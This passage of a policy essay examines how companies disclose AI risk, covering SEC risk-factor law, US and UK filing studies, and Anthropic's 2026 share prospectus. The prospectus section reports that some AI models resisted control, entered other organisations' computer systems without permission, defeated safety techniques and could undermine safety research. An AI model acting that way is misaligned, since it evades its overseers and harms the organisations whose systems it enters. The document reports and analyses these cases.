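Hassani and colleagues also found that companies with very different emissions wrote in similar ways, and they suspect that companies copy each other. Their comparison comes closer to measuring boilerplate than the Cheap Talk Index does, though it covered broad features such as tone and precision, not the actual wording. But the TCFD wanted companies to answer the same questions so that investors could compare them, which would make their reports more alike even if every answer was honest.

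Although the TCFD had invited companies to describe opportunities, the study found that few of these reports were mainly about them. Companies that wrote about climate change mainly as an opportunity were also less likely to promise to do anything about it. Only 3.2% of the companies that made climate commitments wrote this way, compared with 27.7% of those that made none.

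## AI risk in company annual reports

Supporting the TCFD was voluntary, but listed companies in the United States and Britain generally have to describe their risks in their annual reports. By 2025, about two in five listed companies in each country mentioned AI as a risk.

### What the law requires

A listed US company files an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, most companies must include risk factors, which are the "material factors that make an investment" in the company speculative or risky. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, the SEC first advised sellers of "speculative" securities to disclose such factors in 1964. It required them for all share offerings in 1982 and extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. In 2020 it tried to discourage boilerplate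 by making companies put generic risks at the end, under a separate heading.

Item 105 applies a test of financial materiality. An AI catastrophe could pass it because shareholders might lose everything. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 case about merger talks, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Magnitude here means the effect on the company, as it does in the invented risk register.

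Companies also write risk factors to defend themselves in court. *SEC Chairman Atkins Talks “Risk Factors” Reform*, a blog post by the law firm Cooley, mentions two such defences. A 1995 statute protects forecasts from private lawsuits if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them, and courts apply a similar doctrine called "bespeaks caution". Suppose a software company forecasts 20% growth but warns that new AI rules in Europe could delay its main product. If the rules do delay it, investors who sue over the forecast will probably lose.

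These defences encourage long lists of risks, because an extra warning takes little effort to add and might help the company win a lawsuit. A very general warning might not count as "meaningful", so companies also have some reason to be specific. But the defences give them little reason to warn about a catastrophe, after which a lawsuit over a missed forecast would hardly matter. The statute does not cover initial public offerings, so companies have less protection when they first sell shares to the public.

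A warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that other companies could misuse its users' data. Investors sued, arguing that Facebook already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court let the claim go ahead in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding the question.

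This may be the most useful part of the law for anyone worried about AI. If a developer's model had already copied itself to an outside server during a test, the developer would take a legal risk by telling investors only that models "could" do this. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that the stock exchange company Nasdaq wants the SEC to specify that risk factors concern only the future. That could reduce lawsuits, but it would weaken a developer's reason to disclose near misses.

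British law is less detailed. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) explains that the Companies Act 2006 requires the strategic report in a company's annual report to describe the "principal risks and uncertainties" the company faces. The Financial Reporting Council asks companies to describe risks specific to them, but its guidance is not binding. Auditors check that the strategic report is consistent with the accounts, which is a much easier test than whether it covers the right risks.

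### Changes that the SEC proposed in 2026

SEC chairman Paul Atkins wants shorter risk sections. In a February 2026 speech, he argued that companies should not have to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation" (Bloomberg Government, *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures*, 2026).

*Disclosure Reform* (Jenkins, 2026) summarises his two ideas for fixing this. The SEC or each company could publish a separate list of risks that apply to most companies, like the general terms and conditions of a contract. Alternatively, the SEC could protect companies from liability for leaving out the effects of widely publicised events that are "reasonably likely to affect most companies". Jenkins doubts that there is a complete fix, because the SEC can protect companies only from claims under securities law, and they also face other claims.

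The US Chamber of Commerce supports the liability protection. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, argued that when many companies share a risk, investors most need to know how each one is exposed and what it plans to do. For an AI catastrophe, the Chamber's approach would lose little information about adopters, because most of them would report much the same thing. Norges Bank's argument is much stronger for frontier developers. A catastrophe might affect every company, but only a few could cause it, and a shared list would not show what those few were doing to prevent it.

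A formal proposal followed in May. Under the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), about 81% of reporting companies could use the lighter rules for smaller companies, up from about 44%. Those rules let companies leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports. The SEC points out that these companies account for only about 6.5% of the total value of publicly traded shares. It hopes lower costs will persuade more companies to list, and it knows of no significant complaints about the information smaller companies provide now.

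The proposal matters more for AI than one would expect from the 6.5% figure. The full rules would apply only to companies that have at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and have been reporting for at least five years. A newly listed frontier developer of any size could therefore leave risk factors out of its annual reports for five years. It would still need them in its prospectus, and it might keep them in its annual reports for the legal protection. But during those years, Item 105 would not require it to update them annually, even though AI changes every few months.

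The May document was still a proposal in late October. The SEC had also planned a broader disclosure proposal for October, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* listed risk factors as a possible topic. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), published in November, would change several parts of Regulation S-K but not Item 105.

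### AI risk in US filings

The largest study of US filings, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025), comes from Maastricht University. The team searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the rise after 2022. The team checked a random sample of 385 matches and found only two that were not about AI, though this check did not measure how many mentions the search missed.

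Companies' filings for 2024 contained an average of 2.7 different sentences about AI risk. To see what such sentences were about, two researchers hand-coded a sample from 50 companies. They chose the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI risk for the first time but did not mention AI when describing their business. After they removed headings and vague remarks, 444 sentences remained.

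Companies most often cited legal and competitive risks, such as new regulations, lawsuits, copyright, the cost of keeping up with AI, and competitors that used it better. They also mentioned risks that matter to society, mainly cyberattacks, fraud, privacy breaches, and unreliable AI systems.

Many companies described these social risks in terms of their own costs. The technology services company Cognizant wrote that AI applications need testing for security, accuracy and bias, and that this work could "potentially impact our profit margins". This is a clear case of reframing, because it presents safety testing as a threat to profits. But Item 105 requires companies to disclose what could hurt investors, and Cognizant did so. Its disclosure also shows that it expects to spend money on testing.

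The large technology companies tended to blame social harms on other people's misuse of AI and seldom acknowledged their own part in developing it. Meta, for instance, warned that it might not have "insight into, or control over" how others use AI technologies. Any company that releases a model for others to download may lack both, but it still decides whether to release the model.

These findings come from a small sample, and 42% of the sentences first selected came from ten very large companies. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not systematically measure boilerplate, so their conclusion that many disclosures are generic rests on their reading of the text.

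AI risk is even more common in the filings of the largest US companies. *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, from the business research group The Conference Board, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies reported a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The count covers 10-Ks available by 15 August 2025. The most common concern was damage to reputation, cited by 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. The Conference Board's examples include chatbots that offend customers and AI projects that fail to deliver what a company promised. These are ordinary business problems that could be serious without endangering anyone's life.

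### How specific British companies are

In a study funded by the UK AI Security Institute, Jaworski and Sutton tried to measure how much British companies reveal about AI. They collected 9,821 annual reports that 1,362 listed companies published between 2020 and April 2026. A keyword search found 24,189 passages that might be about AI. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then sorted them by whether they described a use of AI, a risk, a supplier or an actual harm.

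The share of reports mentioning AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. It appeared in 68.6% of reports from the large companies in the FTSE 100, but only 6.4% of reports from companies on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. AIM companies must also describe their principal risks, but Britain's corporate governance code does not apply to them.

The model also gave each passage about AI risk one of three ratings. The examples in the table are Jaworski and Sutton's own illustrations, not quotations from companies.

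| Rating | What it means | Example | Share of 2025 reports mentioning AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Could appear unchanged in almost any report | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" | 11.0% |
| Moderate | Names a kind of risk, but not how it would arise or what the company is doing about it | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" | 78.5% |
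| Substantive | Explains the risk and gives a concrete response | The company has set aside £5 million to make three AI systems comply with EU law by a given date | 10.4% |

Only 67 reports in 2025, or 4.3% of that year's total, received the top rating. By this measure, vague reporting is a much bigger problem than pure boilerplate. Most companies told investors which kind of AI risk they faced but not what they were doing about it.

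The 4.3% figure probably understates how many reports contained something useful, because Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its passages received. A report with three moderate passages and one substantive passage would count as moderate.

They also point out that the gap between mentions and substantive reporting has widened every year, from 2.5 percentage points in 2020 to 36.9 in 2025. The gap grew because the rates of mentions and of substantive reporting both rose about fifteenfold. Since 2023, roughly one in ten reports that mention AI risk has been substantive. Reporting on AI risk has therefore become much more common without becoming clearly vaguer, unlike the climate commitments that Bingler and colleagues studied.

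Jaworski and Sutton offer several explanations for the vagueness. Annual reports may be a poor place for detail about new risks, companies may have only just begun to manage AI, or they may mention it mainly to reassure regulators and investors. They may also fear that a specific statement will get them sued. The study cannot show which of these explanations are correct. If inexperience were the main reason, the substantive share should rise as companies learn, but the many companies that started reporting on AI in 2024 and 2025 could have masked an improvement among the others.

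One British rule may make annual reports more detailed. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards that follow the governance code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked. A company that lists AI as a major risk may find it harder to avoid describing its controls. However, the rule does not require specific risk descriptions, and it does not cover companies on AIM.

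### How far to trust the ratings

Jaworski and Sutton tested the language model on 474 passages that a person had also labelled. The model found 97% of the passages about AI risk, and 82% of the passages it labelled as AI risk were labelled correctly. This is accurate enough to show the general trend, especially since the US study found a similar rise with a different method.

The model was much less reliable at sorting risks into ten categories. For each passage, Jaworski and Sutton divided the number of labels that the person and the model both assigned by the number that either assigned. If the person assigned "cybersecurity" and the model assigned "cybersecurity", "regulation" and "reputation", the score would be one-third. The average score was 0.33. They believe the model's extra labels were often valid, which would make the low score less worrying, but the category figures still depend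 heavily on how readily the model assigned labels.

The test had other weaknesses. All the passages came from reports that 15 large companies published in 2023 and 2024, so it could not show how well the model handled small companies or earlier reports. Only one person labelled the passages. When that person and the model disagreed, Jaworski and Sutton reviewed the passage again and chose the label they judged correct. This can fix human mistakes, but a reviewer who has seen the model's answer may be more inclined to agree with it.

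The paper gives no comparable accuracy figures for the three-level rating that produced the 4.3% result. It calls the rating approximate and acknowledges that the line between moderate and substantive is subjective. The finding that most AI risk reporting lacks detail is probably right, because the difference is so large, but a year-to-year change of one or two percentage points would mean little.

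The model made its worst mistakes on actual harm. In the test, it labelled 40 passages as describing harm that AI had caused, and all 40 labels were wrong. Across the whole collection, passages from only seven reports carried the harm label. Jaworski and Sutton read all of them and found real incidents in just four. These findings show that annual reports are a very poor place to look for early signs of danger. They don't show that AI rarely causes harm, because companies may report incidents to regulators or in court documents instead.

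### No category for a catastrophe

The ten risk categories in the British study are competition, cybersecurity, technical failure, regulation, reputation, suppliers, misinformation, jobs, the environment and national security. None covers mass death or loss of human control. If a company had warned that AI might escape human control, the model would probably have counted this as an AI risk and put it under technical failure or national security, so the category figures cannot show whether any British company gave such a warning.

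Jaworski and Sutton checked whether their list had left out anything important. They had a model invent its own labels for 100 passages about AI risk, and it succeeded with 96. The labels fell into eight broad themes, none of which concerned catastrophe. If 3% of such passages had been about catastrophe, a random sample of 96 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one.

But the passages came from the same 15 large companies as the main test, so they were not a random sample. The check also found no theme of misinformation, although that theme appeared in 10.4% of all reports in 2025, so it could easily have missed a rare theme. At most, the check shows that catastrophe is not a common subject in large British companies' reports. Jaworski and Sutton have published all 24,189 passages, so anyone could search them for words such as "extinction".

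Even if their annual reports never mentioned catastrophic AI risk, that would be little reason to criticise most British companies. The best-known frontier developers are not listed in London, so nearly all the companies in this study are adopters or bystanders.

In the more revealing US study, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sorted risks to society using a taxonomy of 24 AI risks that Saeri and Graham had helped to develop. The taxonomy includes dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals against human values. The sample included Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which build advanced AI models. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no sentences about dangerous capabilities, and their results list none about AI pursuing its own goals. This is good evidence that these companies left both subjects out of their risk factors for 2024, though the study could have missed a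 warning that used none of its search terms. Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus, which mentions human extinction, shows that US securities law does not prevent such a warning.

Of the 50 companies, 27 mentioned a risk in the taxonomy's category that combines cyberattacks, weapons and "mass harm". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the theme as misuse such as cyberattacks and fraud. In a typical example, the energy technology company Baker Hughes expected attackers to use AI to become more sophisticated. A chart showing only the category names could wrongly suggest that more than half of the companies had warned investors about mass harm.

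### Competitive risk and slow adoption

Competition was the most common of the ten categories in Britain, mentioned in 27.4% of all 2025 reports, followed by cybersecurity at 25.7% and technical failure at 24.2%. If most of the competition passages warned about adopting AI too slowly, annual reports would regularly give companies and their investors reasons to adopt it faster.

Neither study counted those passages separately. Jaworski and Sutton's category covers any loss of business to AI, including new competitors, lower prices, outdated products and "failure to adapt". Their instructions to the model include the example of a company that fails to adopt AI in time, so they expected some passages like this. The 27.4% is an upper limit for such warnings, and the true figure could be much lower.

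Not all the other passages in the category support adopting more AI. A translation agency might warn that its customers will use a chatbot instead, a problem that buying more AI may not solve. In the US study, competitive risk also includes the large investments companies must make in AI without knowing whether they will pay off, which is a reason for caution. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention companies' fear of "failing to adopt AI fast enough" as one of several concerns. Their two coders agreed 82% of the time about competitive risk, compared with at least 90% for every other kind.

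Many large companies seem to worry about adopting AI badly. The Conference Board counted 45 companies that warned that their reputations could suffer if AI projects failed to deliver, fitted poorly into the business or seemed ineffective. Another eight mentioned problems such as high costs and disappointing returns. Its published summary gives no count of companies that feared adopting AI too slowly.

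Companies that warn about slow adoption are describing Risk A from the invented register. They start from what competitors might do, and neither study gives an example of a company that started from a danger to the public and ended with a plan to buy more AI. These reports are therefore good evidence that companies omit catastrophic AI risk, but little evidence that they turn it into advice to adopt AI.

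More specific reporting would not necessarily change this. Suppose a retailer wrote that competitors' AI pricing systems could take its customers, and that it would spend £5 million on its own system by September. The passage would explain the risk and give a concrete response, so it would meet Jaworski and Sutton's test for a substantive disclosure and get the top rating for a detailed plan to adopt AI faster.

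### Penalties for exaggerated AI claims

The SEC has also punished companies for "AI-washing", or exaggerating what their AI does or how much they use it. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle such charges. In January 2025 the SEC charged Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders needed human help.

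The SEC's head of enforcement says that staff are looking for companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

A company that fears a penalty can check its claims and describe its AI more precisely. The SEC asked for this in 2024, when it told companies to define what they mean by AI, support their claims and describe the risks specific to their business. But a company can also protect itself by saying less about what its AI does and warning more about what could go wrong.

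US filings show some signs of the defensive response. For 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the SEC's scrutiny may help explain this difference. It may also have a more innocent explanation, since a company that makes little use of AI can still be the victim of a cyberattack that uses it.

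US enforcement was probably not the main cause of the growth in warnings, because mentions of AI risk rose almost as high in Britain, where most listed companies do not file 10-Ks. British companies were also more specific about using AI than about its risks. The top rating for specificity went to 33.8% of reports that described a use of AI and 10.4% of those that mentioned a risk. Fear of the SEC cannot explain much of that difference. However, neither study compared companies before and after an enforcement case.

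Companies have reported on cyber risks for longer than on AI risks. Research reviewed by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies wrote more about cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality of their reporting improved. In 2023 the SEC required companies to report how they manage and oversee cyber risks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want similar rules for AI, particularly for the companies most involved in developing it.

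## Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus

The largest US technology companies in the Maastricht study left dangerous AI capabilities out of their risk factors for 2024, and apparently also AI pursuing its own goals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, included both in the prospectus for its first public share offering. The prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, is part of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed with the SEC on 26 October.

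Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors in its own filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public.

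Length is a poor guide to danger, though. The quantum computing company Quantinuum ranked second in Mills's comparison, with 50,400 words, yet few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies initial public offerings (IPOs) at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

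### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus's best-known sentence, Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if someone misuses it or lets it operate with a high degree of autonomy. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full.

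Other passages are more specific about Anthropic. The company writes that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures for them. It describes its existing safeguards as "incomplete" and admits that people have got around them. It also says its most capable models could meaningfully help someone trying to develop a chemical or biological weapon. It discloses that some of its models have resisted control, and that four got into other organisations' computer systems without permission.

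Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out two further warnings. One concerns alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Anthropic's models have become better at defeating some safety techniques, and its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The problem is more serious because the models now write much of Anthropic's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work that is supposed to catch misaligned models.

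Anthropic's other warning is that a catastrophic incident might cost more than any single insurer could cover, and possibly more than the whole insurance industry could. The invented company had the same problem with its $10 trillion risk.

Most of these passages would probably count as more than boilerplate on Jaworski and Sutton's scale. The sentence about extinction might not, since OpenAI or Google could print it unchanged.

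### From humanity to "our business"

A risk factor has to explain why an investment is risky, so the prospectus has to explain how each of these dangers could hurt Anthropic. The passages on autonomous AI quoted by ABC News and Ortutay show how it does this.

| Warning | Who is harmed |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Everyone |
| AI systems could take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention" | The sentence names nobody |
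| A serious incident at any developer could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" | The AI industry |
| These responses "could adversely affect our business" | Anthropic and its shareholders |

By the last row, the harm is bad publicity and new rules. The rules might protect the public from the next incident, but in a risk factor they count as part of the damage. The last two steps also require a public that is alive to be angry and a government that is able to regulate, so they apply to the aftermath of a serious accident but not to extinction.

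This is reframing. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) likewise criticizes the whole risk section for presenting job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. Anthropic even lists its own openness as a risk, warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

Still, Anthropic states the danger to humanity plainly in its filing, and investors who read it will at least learn that the company's own staff worry about extinction. Cognizant, by contrast, presented safety testing as a threat to its profit margins without mentioning anyone who might be hurt.

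### The missing odds

None of the risk passages that reporters quoted gives a probability of catastrophe, a loss in dollars, or a test result that would make Anthropic stop. The 240,000-word filing could contain one of these elsewhere, but journalists looking for its most startling lines would probably have noticed a stated chance of extinction.

Anthropic's people have been much more precise elsewhere. Nolan reports that chief executive Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put it above 10% within the decade. According to The State of AI, a news site, he also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

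In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Investors learn that concerns "have been raised" within Anthropic, but not whether the company shares them or how likely it thinks the outcome is. Someone who had read only the filing could suppose that the chance was one in a million, whereas Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1% a year.

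There are decent reasons to leave such numbers out. They are personal opinions with no track record, and Amodei's has no stated time limit. A company that printed one would also have to defend it in court and update it. But Anthropic could have given investors a threshold without a probability, for instance by naming a test failure that would delay a release.

Mowshowitz found no promise of that kind. In September, Amodei had published an essay calling for AI developers to pace the frontier, or limit how fast they advance. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company but will take the other steps only if the rest of the industry does too. That is reasonable if slowing down alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival. It also means shareholders cannot learn from the prospectus how bad a test result would have to be before Anthropic stopped on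 its own. New laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans separately, so shareholders can also look there.

### Building AI to make it safer

In their letter in the filing, the founders write that AI is so powerful that people can use it "for ill as well as good", and that they founded Anthropic largely to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". Ortutay reads the share sale as part of this pitch, a step towards reducing the risks Anthropic describes.

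The reasoning is roughly that somebody is going to build very powerful AI. A developer that cares about safety can study the most capable models, and influence how others behave, only if it has such models itself. Building them takes enormous amounts of money, so by this reasoning, people who buy Anthropic's shares are helping to make AI safer.

Of all the documents so far, the prospectus comes closest to turning a catastrophe into a reason for more AI. Anthropic's founders name the danger, which COSO and the consultants never considered, and then offer their own product as part of the answer. But they are arguing for building AI and investing in it, not advising a supermarket to adopt it. They also held this view long before lawyers drafted the prospectus's risk factors, so the prospectus cannot have caused them to treat the danger as a reason for more AI.

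The argument might be correct. To judge it, an investor would want to know how much of the money goes to safety, but a September draft of the prospectus gave no figure. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report on the draft in The Straits Times, says Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear. The company had separately disclosed that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That sounds low, although some safety research depends more on skilled researchers than on computing power.

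The commercial plan is also in tension with the letter. According to Mowshowitz, the plan centers on "closing the loop", which means using AI models to develop better ones, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Yet Ortutay quotes the company's warning that this process could take AI "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Risk A and Risk B from the invented register both appear in this real filing, and the plan that reduces the danger of falling behind may increase the danger of catastrophe.

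### Liability for leaving something out

US law is stricter about a prospectus than about an annual report. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated properly.

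In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners*, a 2024 case about a company's regular reports, the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. The Court contrasted that rule with Section 11, which does cover a company's complete silence on a subject it had to discuss.

Suppose a developer knew before its offering that a model had failed an important safety test and did not disclose it. An investor buys at $83, the news comes out, and the price falls to $50. The investor could claim up to $33 a share, minus any part of the fall that the developer could show had another cause. No investor can recover more than the offering price. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so its buyers could claim at most roughly that amount under Section 11.

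This gives a developer a strong reason to disclose failed tests and near misses, which may be the best early signs of something worse. It does much less to address the catastrophe itself. After an extinction there would be no share price and no court, and victims of a smaller disaster would get nothing under Section 11 unless they owned shares.

The omission of the executives' estimates of the risk of human extinction is harder to judge. Investors could argue that few facts are more material than a chief executive's estimate of that risk. Anthropic could answer that the estimate was an opinion and that newspapers had already reported it widely.

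### Candour or legal protection

Before the filing, The State of AI argued that existential risk had been an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic, because talking about it had helped the company stand out. Getting it wrong in a signed prospectus has more serious consequences. Mills calls the prospectus "unusually candid", and its admissions about failing safeguards and weakening tests support that, because they are unflattering and specific to Anthropic, and outsiders could not have established all of them.

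A cynic would reply that adding a warning is easy and helps the company defend itself against investors who later claim that nobody mentioned the danger. The statute that protects forecasts does not cover a company's first share sale, but courts can still consider clear warnings. The warnings may even have helped with marketing. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), one investor welcomed the attention that Anthropic's talk of doom had attracted, saying, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow".

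Although the warnings protect Anthropic from claims by its shareholders, someone injured by a Claude model could quote them to show that the company had foreseen the danger, which would help to prove negligence. Another investor told Axios that talk of doom might prompt the White House to take a stake in the company.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in the prospectus, to sound like a normal company. Mills calls the same text the wildest set of IPO risk factors in history. Mills is comparing the language with that of other prospectuses, for which it is extreme, while Mowshowitz is comparing it with what Anthropic's own staff have written, which is much stronger.

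The sentence about extinction looks like old information to readers of technology news, and it is the part that best fits the cynical reading. It would also have been hard to omit after Hubinger's public remarks. The law may have an awkward side effect: a developer whose staff never discussed extinction in public would have found it easier to omit.

The filing does contain evidence that Anthropic will give up business for its principles, although the example doesn't involve the catastrophe at issue. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated Anthropic a national security risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic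 warns investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm".

### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

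Extinction would defeat that purpose, so under COSO's definition of risk, Anthropic's register ought to include it even if the managers ignored the share price. The directors could also delay a dangerous model without arguing that the delay would benefit shareholders.

The duty is weak in other ways. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, not members of the public, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors generally meet the duty if they make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have approved, so a decision to release the model can meet it too.

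The status does not change the test for risk factors either. They still concern danger to the investment, and one of their headings covers Anthropic's unusual governance. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted that some investors might discount the shares because of that governance.

The result of this balancing depends largely on who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic, that they and the employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. With that much control, the founders can resist shareholders who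 want a risky release, but they can also ignore a pension fund that wants a safer one, so pressure like that from Climate Action 100+ would have to work by persuasion.

Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders, at least every two years, on how it has served its purpose and the people it affects. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort more than results. He proposes that the company also publish a "Public Risk Statement" describing the risks to everyone else and identifying who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

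That would bring something like impact materiality to a US developer. Chakravorti's examples are less convincing than the idea. They include a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic text for a different developer, and Anthropic could fairly say it caused neither harm. The examples come from a register of AI harms that he created himself, and none is a catastrophe. A statement limited to past harms would leave out the harm that Anthropic's staff fear most.

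### The sale, and the other developers

Anthropic amended its October filing twice. The first amendment, on 2 November, set no price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026). The second, on 10 November, set a range of $70 to $78 a share. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, notes that the resulting valuation was well short of the $2 trillion some had floated a few weeks earlier, and that AI shares were falling at the time.

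Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range, and raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed the day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), while US share indexes hit seven-month lows.

The warnings evidently did not put investors off, but investors may still have believed them. Most had heard them before. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, had told Axios in September that he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures "with real financial consequences". That can be rational even for someone who accepts Amodei's odds, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too.

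Anthropic's size does strengthen its shareholders' interest in safety. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) cites the second amendment's figure of about 13.1 billion shares after the offering. At $97 each, those shares were worth almost $1.3 trillion. At that value, the $200 million of extra testing in the invented example would be worth about $1.3 billion to shareholders. But a real delay could cost Anthropic far more than $200 million. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. The company linked its revenue to new models in the September draft.

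SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers rockets and satellites as well as AI, yet its risk section is shorter than Anthropic's. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes", and the Reuters report found that few companies, if any, had suggested that their technology could cause human extinction. If they are right, two developers of advanced AI went public within six months of each other under the same disclosure rules and only one gave investors such a warning, so the rules apparently leave companies a great deal of discretion.

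OpenAI announced in June that it had filed its own paperwork with the SEC, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). That filing was confidential, so the public can't see from it how OpenAI would word the same risk.

Anthropic's later annual reports could show whether its warnings become vaguer over time, as the Australian companies' climate promises did. However, the SEC's May proposal might let the company leave risk factors out of those reports.

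## Mandatory emissions and safety reporting

Anthropic and SpaceX could write such different risk sections because US law lets each company judge which dangers matter to investors and how to describe them. Some other laws leave much less to judgement because they require a company to publish a measured quantity, such as the tonnes of carbon dioxide it emits or the number of times inspectors found its mines unsafe.

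Researchers have studied four of these laws closely. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) examines a British rule on listed companies' emissions. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) examines a US programme for factories and other industrial facilities, and *Showing off cleaner hands* (Mésonnier and Nguyen, 2021) examines a French rule for investors. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* summarises research on US mines by Hans Christensen and three colleagues.

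Like Hejrani's study of TCFD supporters, all four compare changes at the affected companies with changes at similar ones that the law did not cover. For example, if British factories cut their emissions by 10% while comparable German ones cut theirs by 2%, this method would attribute the 8-point difference to the law. That is valid only if both groups would have changed at the same rate without the law.

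| Law | What companies had to report | Comparison group | Change relative to that group |
|---|---|---|---|
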